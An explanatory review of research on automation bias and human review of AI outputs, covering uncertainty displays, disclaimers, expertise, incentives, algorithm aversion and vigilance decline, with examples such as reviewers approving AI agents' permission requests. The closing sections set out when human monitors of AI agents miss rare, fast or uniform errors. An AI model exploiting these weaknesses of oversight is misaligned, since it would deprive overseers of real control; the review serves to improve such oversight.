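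In a second experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some readers saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The AUC, which measures how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence. Readers seem to have taken length as a sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may encourage long explanations, because people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, it produces the text that best fits that answer, which will usually be an argument for it.

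The same experiment tested explanations that began by saying the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and readers' confidence rose with each step. The researchers then looked only at the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Among these, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using data selected after the experiment, but it suggests that well-chosen wording can convey some of the information in the model's probabilities.

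Participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves were no more accurate when the hedges matched. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so when they learned that an answer was doubtful, they had no better one to replace it. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

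If the manager doubts the claim about noise limits, she can ask an engineer or leave it out. The participants had to pick an answer, so their accuracy doesn't reflect the benefit of these options, and the experiment probably understates how useful a good hedge is at work.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar result. Confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which of the answers with the same score were wrong. Suppose 100 answers each have a score of 80%, and the reader has no way to check them and no better source. She does best to accept them all, and she will be wrong 20 times, the same as without the scores.

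### Hedges and the urge to check

The wording of a hedge matters as well as its accuracy. In a 2024 experiment on medical questions by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, summarised by Villavicencio and colleagues, starting answers with "I'm not sure, but" made participants rely less on the AI when it was wrong. An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty worked less well, possibly because readers take the first-person phrase as a comment on that particular answer, while the impersonal one could mean that doctors in general don't know.

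A hedge might help most by prompting people to check the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested this in a pilot study for a workshop. Participants answered obscure quiz questions with help from a chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers began with "I'm not sure", and half carried a citation unrelated to the question. Participants could click a button to open the source.

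People opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. When they opened it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching citation but only 16% of those with an unrelated one. Designers hope hedges will prompt this kind of checking. The 70% rate is far above that in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, where people checked a citation for about 10% of answers.

Only six people took part, and the paper includes no significance tests. Across all trials, checked or not, the hedge reduced adoption from 60% to 50% for answers with unrelated citations and from 63% to 57% for those with matching ones. The two drops differ by only about two answers in 60. Oddly, the published averages imply that when people didn't open the citation, they adopted almost every answer with an unrelated one but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although the two should have looked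 much the same unopened. The study also doesn't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so it cannot show whether anyone caught more errors. The idea deserves a proper trial, preferably with a few hundred people.

### When people doubt right answers too

An uncertainty display can also make people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected good advice. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. They could earn a small bonus for correct answers.

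One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw it with red or pink shading on the words to which the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the advice without the final answer, so they had to work out what it recommended.

The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give people's sensitivity (d′) and how much doubt they needed before rejecting advice (c).

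| Advice shown | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| With uncertain words shaded | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Shading cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 38%, but it also appears to have cut the share of right advice they followed, from 66% to 52%. The second drop could be chance, but with the jars, too, shading significantly reduced how often people fully adopted an estimate that was better than their own. For the most part, shading seems to have made people more willing to reject whatever they were shown.

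Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, half of the advice was wrong. If the AI were instead right in 90 of 100 disagreements, the rates in the table imply that shading would lead people to reject about 13 more pieces of correct advice and about two more pieces of wrong advice. Few users would want that unless following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

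A few things likely explain why shading worked so much less well here than in the SUV experiment. The flaw in a bad logical argument usually lies in a step of the reasoning, but the shading marked individual words. The researchers had generated wrong advice on purpose, so its word probabilities may have had little to do with whether the conclusion was true. People were also not supposed to consult anything else, so someone who saw a red word could only think harder about a question that most people had already got wrong. In the SUV experiment, someone who saw a red number could check that specific fact by asking a second question.

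People's own confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had decided correctly. Across all groups, confidence on the logic questions rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly, and this pattern was clearest in the group with shading. That group also spent longer on the advice than the group that saw it without shading, and rated it less accurate and less helpful. These results mean a company that tested this design on its customers would probably drop it.

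### Warnings that apply to everything

The plain disclaimer did best on the logic questions, and was the only one of the three designs to improve the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice by more than chance would readily explain. This is odd, because a disclaimer can't show which answers are wrong. Perhaps it led people to reread the argument, which can expose a flaw in the logic. Rereading a claim about heating bills wouldn't help people check it against the trial.

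The result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, and only this one was statistically significant at the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.04. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would be nearly even. The disclaimer did not produce a similar improvement in the task with the jars, and Bo and colleagues doubt that its effect would last once people had seen it many times.

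Other evidence suggests that general warnings about AI may not help. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they took its advice. In another experiment in the review, warnings about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce how much particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them.

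More specific warnings look more promising. The same review cites an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, and then became better at catching its errors and deciding when to rely on it, across three tasks. The manager could use a note that her tool often drops qualifications such as "up to" from trial results, because she would know what to look for and in which claims. But someone would first have to find out how the tool fails, and then update the note as the developer changed the model.

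### Displays that replace checking

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty, which help people locate the doubt, work better than simpler ones. In the study, 192 people each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Everyone could open links or search the web. A control group saw no sign of uncertainty. A second group saw a single bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for words to which the model had given lower probabilities.

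None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than the control group did. The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked outside sources less, both through links and web searches.

This last result is the most worrying for designers, because these participants had a way to resolve their doubts and the display seems to have led them to use it less. One explanation is that a diagram full of percentages looks like an assessment someone has already done. The CSIRO participants similarly mistook an AI's defence of its answer for a check. The effect of the shaded words may have a related cause, since a few red words can make everything around them look safe. The results fit these explanations but don't establish them.

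The questions were difficult enough that many people might have failed even with a perfect display. The uncertainty signals also came from GPT-4o mini, a small model, and current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good signals, because they wanted to see how people respond to displays as they are. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail. The groups differed both in how the software estimated uncertainty and in how it drew the result, so the diagram might have reduced checking because of its format rather than its detail.

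A detailed display also gives the reader more to work out. *U-Lens* (2026), a project on uncertainty in long AI answers, divides a reader's response to uncertainty into interpreting it, evaluating it and deciding what to do. If the manager sees "field trials" shaded in pink, she has to work out whether the shading marks uncertainty about whether the trials happened or only about the wording, whether that matters to her budget, and where to look. In the SUV experiment the display marked only the measurements, so most of this was obvious.

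### What a badly calibrated display does

Readers seem to take displays of uncertainty largely at face value, so a bad display can mislead them. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of explanations, assigning "sure" and "not sure" to answers without regard to the model's actual confidence. Readers still believed the confident versions more. They had no way of knowing that the phrases were uninformative, and neither would most users of a commercial product.

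An overconfident display makes people skip checks they ought to make. Suppose the manager's tool prints "95% confident" on claims that are right only 80% of the time. If a check takes 46 seconds and has a 74% chance of catching an error, she would correctly reason from the displayed number that a claim is worth checking only if a mistake would waste more than about 20 minutes of her time. The true threshold is about five minutes, so she would wrongly skip claims where a mistake would waste between five and 20 minutes.

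Misplaced flags can do a different kind of harm, by giving the reviewer false confidence in the unflagged answers or drawing her attention away from errors. In the example of 100 answers with 20 errors, if the display flags 30 answers at random, those 30 contain six errors on average. She catches about four, the same as if she had picked 30 herself. But she now trusts the other 70 answers more, even though they contain 14 errors and are no more reliable than before. If the flags mostly landed on unusual names and technical terms that happened to be correct, the flagged answers might contain only three errors, and she would catch about two, fewer than with the display off.

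An underconfident display wastes a reviewer's time. If the tool flagged 80 of 100 answers, the flags would barely narrow down what she needed to check, and with time for only six, she would still have to guess which ones to choose.

Two-colour schemes carry a particular risk because seeing green can encourage people to stop checking. Spatharioti and colleagues showed a measurement in green if its probability was above 50%. Even with perfect calibration, a figure at 51% would be wrong almost half the time, yet it would look the same as one at 99%. The green did no visible harm in their experiment, but they had designed the tool's errors to have low confidence, so few people would have seen a wrong number in green.

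A vendor could reduce these risks by measuring how often flagged and unflagged claims are wrong and printing both rates beside the display. For example, a note saying "Half of the flagged claims and one in 14 of the unflagged ones are wrong" would give the manager both values of p she needs for her calculation. The rates would have to be measured on reports like hers, since a display that works well on trivia questions may not work well on reports about heat pumps.

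## Whether expertise, training or motivation protects against automation bias

The housing manager may accept the 30% figure because her tool is usually right, even with a source beside every claim and a measured error rate under the list. The AI Act and the professions set a higher standard for the people they put in charge of checking. The bank's loan officer knows credit, has been trained on the system and has to answer for his decisions. None of these three protections has reliably stopped people from accepting wrong outputs, though knowledge of the field seems to help most, by amounts that vary widely between experiments.

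### Errors in a flight simulator

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today (2000), the volunteers were 80 students, half of whom had the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

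The aided students tended to miss events the computer failed to announce (errors of omission) and to take wrong actions it recommended (errors of commission), even though their instruments showed the events and contradicted the recommendations. Aviation Today reported that their response rate was far lower than that of the students who had only the instruments.

*Automation*, a NASA study of the same problem, compared performance on identical events with and without an aid. It concluded that having the aid, rather than a general tendency to complacency, caused the omission errors. But the aid also modestly improved performance when it worked properly, so whether an aid does more good than harm depends on how often it fails. If an aid raised performance by two percentage points when it worked and lowered it by 40 when it missed an event (both figures are invented), it would do more good than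 harm as long as it missed fewer than about one event in 20.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They explained the errors through attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who has to answer a radio call and finish a fuel calculation will attend mostly to those, because they are not automated.

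*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information and less likely to think hard about the information they have. Putting a quoted passage beside each claim would help the manager if she never opens the source, but it would help less if she reads "up to 30%" without thinking about "up to".

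The simulator's computer gave prompts and recommendations, but a language model can also write a paragraph defending its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known test of whether expertise protects against automation bias is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues from 2023, before language models were common in clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and saw a suggested category for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Twelve of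 the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so their agreement with a suggestion was very weak evidence that it was right. They may have rejected some wrong suggestions in favour of another wrong category, so the second figure may slightly understate their skill. Very experienced radiologists departed from about 18% of the right suggestions and corrected about 46% of the wrong ones. Experience seems to have made them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious in general.

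They still misread more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how much of this the suggestions caused, because it doesn't include how the radiologists would have done alone. It compares wrong suggestions with right ones, and the right ones may have raised the scores in the middle column. An AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also be a poor product, and people might respond differently to one that is rarely wrong.

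*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for experts. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 either way for very experienced readers.

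The very experienced group supplied only 30 such readings, probably from three people, and a constant total could hide changes on individual scans. The study still broadly agrees with the mammogram experiment. So does *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), in which 20 radiology residents read written descriptions of breast cases, some with a wrong AI interpretation attached. Residents with more training had much lower odds of matching the wrong interpretation (odds ratio 0.09). If junior residents matched it half the time, senior ones would match it about 8% of the time. With only 20 residents, the estimated size of the effect is unreliable, but its direction is believable.

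Doctors in ordinary practice may catch more errors than the mammogram experiment suggests. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. Even so, patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of the cases.

Experience probably helps because it makes checking quicker and better. A senior radiologist can form her own view of a scan in about the time it takes to read the AI's suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If this explanation is right, experts should lose much of their protection outside their own field.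 The housing manager would probably notice a wrong rent figure, but she should be more likely to miss an error about heat pump noise, a subject in which she is a novice.

### Training in AI and practice with it

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, to test whether wrong advice from a language model would mislead doctors who had already been trained in AI as well as medicine. The doctors could choose whether to use the advice. Those who received some erroneous recommendations made less accurate diagnoses than those who received only error-free ones.

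Training had not made these doctors immune, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. Like the mammogram experiment, the trial also compared wrong advice with right advice, so the difference between the groups includes any benefit from right advice. In a later paper, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests another remedy, a nudge that combines information about the model's general accuracy with a cue about the particular case.

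People might also learn to spot errors by working with an AI for a while. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people who used a chatbot to check news for a month. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four headline-and-picture pairs were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and Google search, and then judged four new pairs alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

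The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while people had access to it. But in the test that followed each discussion, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the fall came from people judging fake items to be real, while accuracy on real items barely changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart rather than simply more trusting, since more trust should also have led them to accept more of the real items.

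The 15-point decline is measured from the test after the first chatbot session, although MIT's own article about the study, Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes it as a decline from "before the study started". The tests at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill. On those, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that some of the 15-point decline came from short-term dependence or fatigue right after using the chatbot, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

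The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom could explain part of the decline. Still, a month of being corrected by an AI produced no measurable improvement in people's own judgement, although some of them thought it had. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as having come to believe that the chatbot was teaching them, and another 14 as having become passive. This sorting was rather loose, as they used the same participant's remarks to illustrate both the passive group and a group of growing sceptics.

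The study is weaker evidence about catching a chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers had removed the six items out of 55 that their system misjudged. Participants therefore had little chance to practise disagreeing with the system when it was wrong. A training course could give people that practice by planting errors and revealing them afterwards.

### Accountability, pay and feedback

People who have something to lose from a mistake may be less prone to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested this on professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable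 in the first place, so this doesn't show that an employer could produce the same effect by telling staff they are accountable.

A later experiment by Skitka's team had a more positive result. Holding people accountable for accuracy reduced both overreliance and errors of commission, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The effect may depend on what people are accountable for. People who must answer for accuracy have a reason to look at the instruments, but those who must explain their overall performance could try to look fast or avoid overriding the system.

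Recent experiments with language models have mostly used money to motivate participants. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

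In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% overstates the chatbot's harm, because its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A fairer measure is accuracy on all the puzzles, whether or not people consulted the chatbot. It was 46% for people working alone, 71% where the chatbot gave right answers and 32% where it gave wrong ones, so wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Shaw and Nave say surrender differs from automation bias because a person who surrenders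 stops deliberating altogether, but we can't tell from answers alone whether somebody deliberated and was persuaded.

In another experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table compares this group with one that had neither the rewards nor the feedback. The rows for sensitivity (d′) and for how much doubt people needed before rejecting an answer (c) are rough because they are calculated from the published averages.

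| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overridden | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Wrong answers overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong AI answers that people overrode, and people also followed more of the right ones. Nearly all of the change came from people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not from general distrust. Most of the uncertainty displays produced worse results.

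Still, motivated people followed 58% of the wrong answers on puzzles where they consulted the chatbot. They were right 64% of the time on a single puzzle that each person had to solve without it, so wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the other group. The incentive improved people's reasoning, but a wrong answer from the chatbot still undid much of that improvement.

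The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback may explain much of the result, since people who followed the chatbot and then learned they were wrong could infer that it was unreliable. Few workplaces offer similar feedback. The loan officer may never hear what happened to an applicant he refused, and the manager might learn about the heat-pump bills two winters later.

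### The option of saying "I don't know"

A reviewer can also decline to decide, which is often best when she can't judge an output. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. Some could ask an AI, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

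In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 6%. Showing the AI's advice automatically, as many search engines do, had much the same effect. When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI got about 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI averaged 76 out of 100, and people without it averaged 30.

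The researchers then paid some people ten cents for each right answer, charged them ten cents for each wrong one, and did neither when they declined to answer. In one experiment, they repeated this rule before every question. People with the AI then declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also asked the AI less often, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. These improvements are small compared with the effect of having the AI at all, since people who were paid and had no AI declined 41% of the questions.

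People with the AI were wrong on about 76% of the questions and right on 16%, so they lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions. People without it were wrong on about 32% and right on 27%, and lost an average of three cents. These stakes were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones, or a threat to people's reputations, might have a stronger effect. They also tested only one kind of question, and only with advice that was almost always wrong.

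### When following the machine is sensible

The participants tested by Marcoccia and colleagues didn't know how unreliable the AI was. This weakens the researchers' argument that, because the AI was so unreliable, their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. In the researchers' own checks, leading models often answered most of these questions correctly, so someone used to such models had reason to expect good answers. With ten cents to win or lose, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. In an experiment with these stakes, people who had the AI were on average 73.5% confident. Answering was the right choice for someone with that much confidence, even though the confidence was mistaken.

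Some researchers therefore doubt that "bias" or "complacency" is the right word for much of what these experiments measure. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation for people's errors with automation, when the errors may instead result from complex decision making under uncertainty. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the system is statistically superior. Their first experiment even illustrates it. Let r be the share of the chatbot's answers that are right. Access to the chatbot raises average accuracy if

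71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) > 45.8

which is true whenever r is above about 0.36. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people with access to it still did about five points better overall than people without it. This assumes that people would respond in the same way to a better or worse chatbot, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

If a system is usually right, following it can be sensible even when the reviewer disagrees. Suppose a bank's system is right in 97% of cases, a loan officer working alone would be right in 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 applications, only the system would be right in 194, and only the officer would be right in 24. If he overrode the system whenever they disagreed, he would fix 24 mistakes and make 194 new ones. If the system were right only 70% of the time, only he would be right in 240 applications and only the system in 140, so he would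 do better to follow his own judgment.

He should override the system that is 97% accurate when he has a particular reason to, such as the electrician's maternity leave. But even looking for such a reason takes time. If a check takes 46 seconds and catches 74% of errors, checking this system is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about 35 minutes.

In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct. A system that is right in only 70% of cases would achieve this less than 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to think this one was much better than that. An inexperienced radiologist who deferred to it may have judged reasonably from a misleading sample. A very experienced one could have noticed some of the later errors and trusted it less.

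To distinguish bias from sensible reliance, researchers need to know what people had reason to believe about a system's accuracy. They could truthfully tell participants that a system is right 97%, 80% or 60% of the time and see whether participants follow it less when its accuracy is lower. If participants follow the 60% system almost as readily as the 97% one, even though they could do better alone, their reliance is hard to defend. The residents' experiment counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong one as automation bias, but a resident might have made the same mistake alone. A group without the AI would show how often that happens.

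Ignoring good evidence that is easy to check is also a sign of bias. The students in the flight simulator had the correct readings in front of them, but those with a computer aid still did worse than those without one. This is hard to explain as an attempt to save effort, although the students may have needed their attention for other tasks. Failing to check is much easier to excuse when someone is reading a fluent paragraph about heat pumps and the trial data is behind a paywall.

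People should also rely on AI less when the stakes are higher, and they did in the experiments that tested this. Those who stood to gain or lose money consulted the AI less or overrode more of its mistakes. People can reasonably accept advice they haven't checked, but they shouldn't be more confident in it than its record justifies. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, however, access to the chatbot raised average confidence by about 12 points, roughly twice the gain in accuracy, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

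A loan officer who rightly follows a 97% accurate system in every ordinary case catches almost none of its errors. A bank that presents him to regulators as a check on the system would be overstating what he adds.

### Rejecting a system that is usually right

People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), whom Shaw and Nave cite, found that people who have seen an algorithm err may avoid it even when it performs better than they do. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, treats algorithm aversion as a risk alongside automation bias.

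Abandoning the system can be the worse mistake. Suppose the electrician's case shakes the officer so much that he stops using the system, which is right 97% of the time, and relies on his own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. The mistake he remembers would have been fixed, but over the next 1,000 applications the bank would make 200 mistakes instead of 30, and nobody would have a list of the extra 170.

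Research on human advisers has long found that people underuse advice too. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when averaging the two views would be more accurate. Their own participants overused the AI's advice, possibly because most of them had no view of their own about the films. Participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before getting advice, and they did not follow about a third of the correct advice that differed from their answers.

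Seeing an AI make errors doesn't always discourage people from relying on it. Shaw and Nave's paid participants got feedback on every puzzle and used a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Yet when they consulted it, they followed its right answers slightly more often than the other group did. They could work through a puzzle and judge each answer, so they had less need to judge the chatbot as a whole. A manager who can't evaluate a claim about acoustics can rely only on the tool's reputation, which one embarrassing mistake could greatly change.

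Trusting an AI too much and trusting it too little are both common mistakes, perhaps because people often learn about its errors only when one causes trouble. A loan officer who has heard no complaints for a year has little reason to doubt the system, while a colleague at another branch who dealt with one notorious refusal may distrust the same software for years. Both would do better to rely on a measured error rate than on their own experience, provided the bank had checked enough decisions to know the rate.

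## How review decays over many decisions

A bank that measures how often its system errs should also measure how many of those errors its loan officer catches. The result may depend on when the bank tests him, because how well he checks his first ten files of the morning may be a poor guide to how well he checks his sixtieth. An employee who approves the actions of five AI agents could reach her sixtieth request in half an hour.

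Tiredness is only part of the decline that people tend to call fatigue. Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare, when every warning looks the same, and when alerts arrive faster than anyone could read them. Rest may not help a reviewer who misses errors because she almost never sees one.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched their screens, the more signals they missed, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring by military crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then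 more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. In most later experiments, detection levelled off within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the fall came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows typical results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

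Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference to their performance, but a telephone call in the middle of a session could restore it. Exhaustion therefore seems a poor explanation for the decline, since a phone call gives little rest.

Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people start to need more evidence before reporting a signal (a higher criterion, c). That same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that people become worse at telling signals from the background (a lower sensitivity, d′). A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while because they daydream or doze off. This would reduce both correct detections and false alarms, so it could easily be mistaken for either of the other two in the data. *Vigilance and Target Detection* favours the higher-criterion explanation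 for many tasks, and suggests that people may simply be learning how rare the signals are. It finds real losses of sensitivity mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

People are also less likely to detect a signal when more events go by each minute, even if the ratio of signals to harmless events stays the same. They do worse, too, when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest in between. An agent's actions come fast and irregularly, which makes them hard to monitor.

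Unlike a radar blip, a permission request stops the agent and waits for an answer, so the user can't miss it by looking away, though she may answer it without reading it. Mackworth's results therefore apply most directly to people "on the loop", who watch a stream of agent activity and step in when something looks wrong.

### Rare errors

Airport screeners see thousands of harmless bags for every one that contains a weapon. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

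Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment in 2007 with 20 people and 1,400 pictures each. For half of the volunteers, they added a key that reversed the previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

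People who could change their answers missed just as many tools at first, but then corrected many of these mistakes. They had evidently noticed the tool a moment after pressing the key for "absent". A user approving an agent's commands could likewise notice the word "production" just as she clicks, which is too late if the command runs immediately.

For the people who couldn't correct themselves, the published averages, including false alarm rates, give a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three levels of rarity, while the criterion rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4 as tools became rarer. These figures are rough because there were so few false alarms, but they suggest that rarity did not reduce people's ability to recognise a tool and made them much readier to answer "absent". *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the usual pattern in the same way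 and adds that people give up searching sooner.

The effect has been hard to eliminate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's team tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms. Slowing people down didn't work, which is a little puzzling because letting them correct themselves did. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that the delay may have been too short, or that people waited before they began to search.

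People miss extremely rare errors much more often than moderately rare ones. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who regularly catches an agent's wrong file names might still miss a rare command that publishes the company's passwords.

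It isn't clear how far these results apply to slower work. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, and that a large study found that rarity had no significant effect on their accuracy. Baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. The housing manager comparing a claim with its source is closer to the radiologist, and the user clicking through permission requests is closer to the screener.

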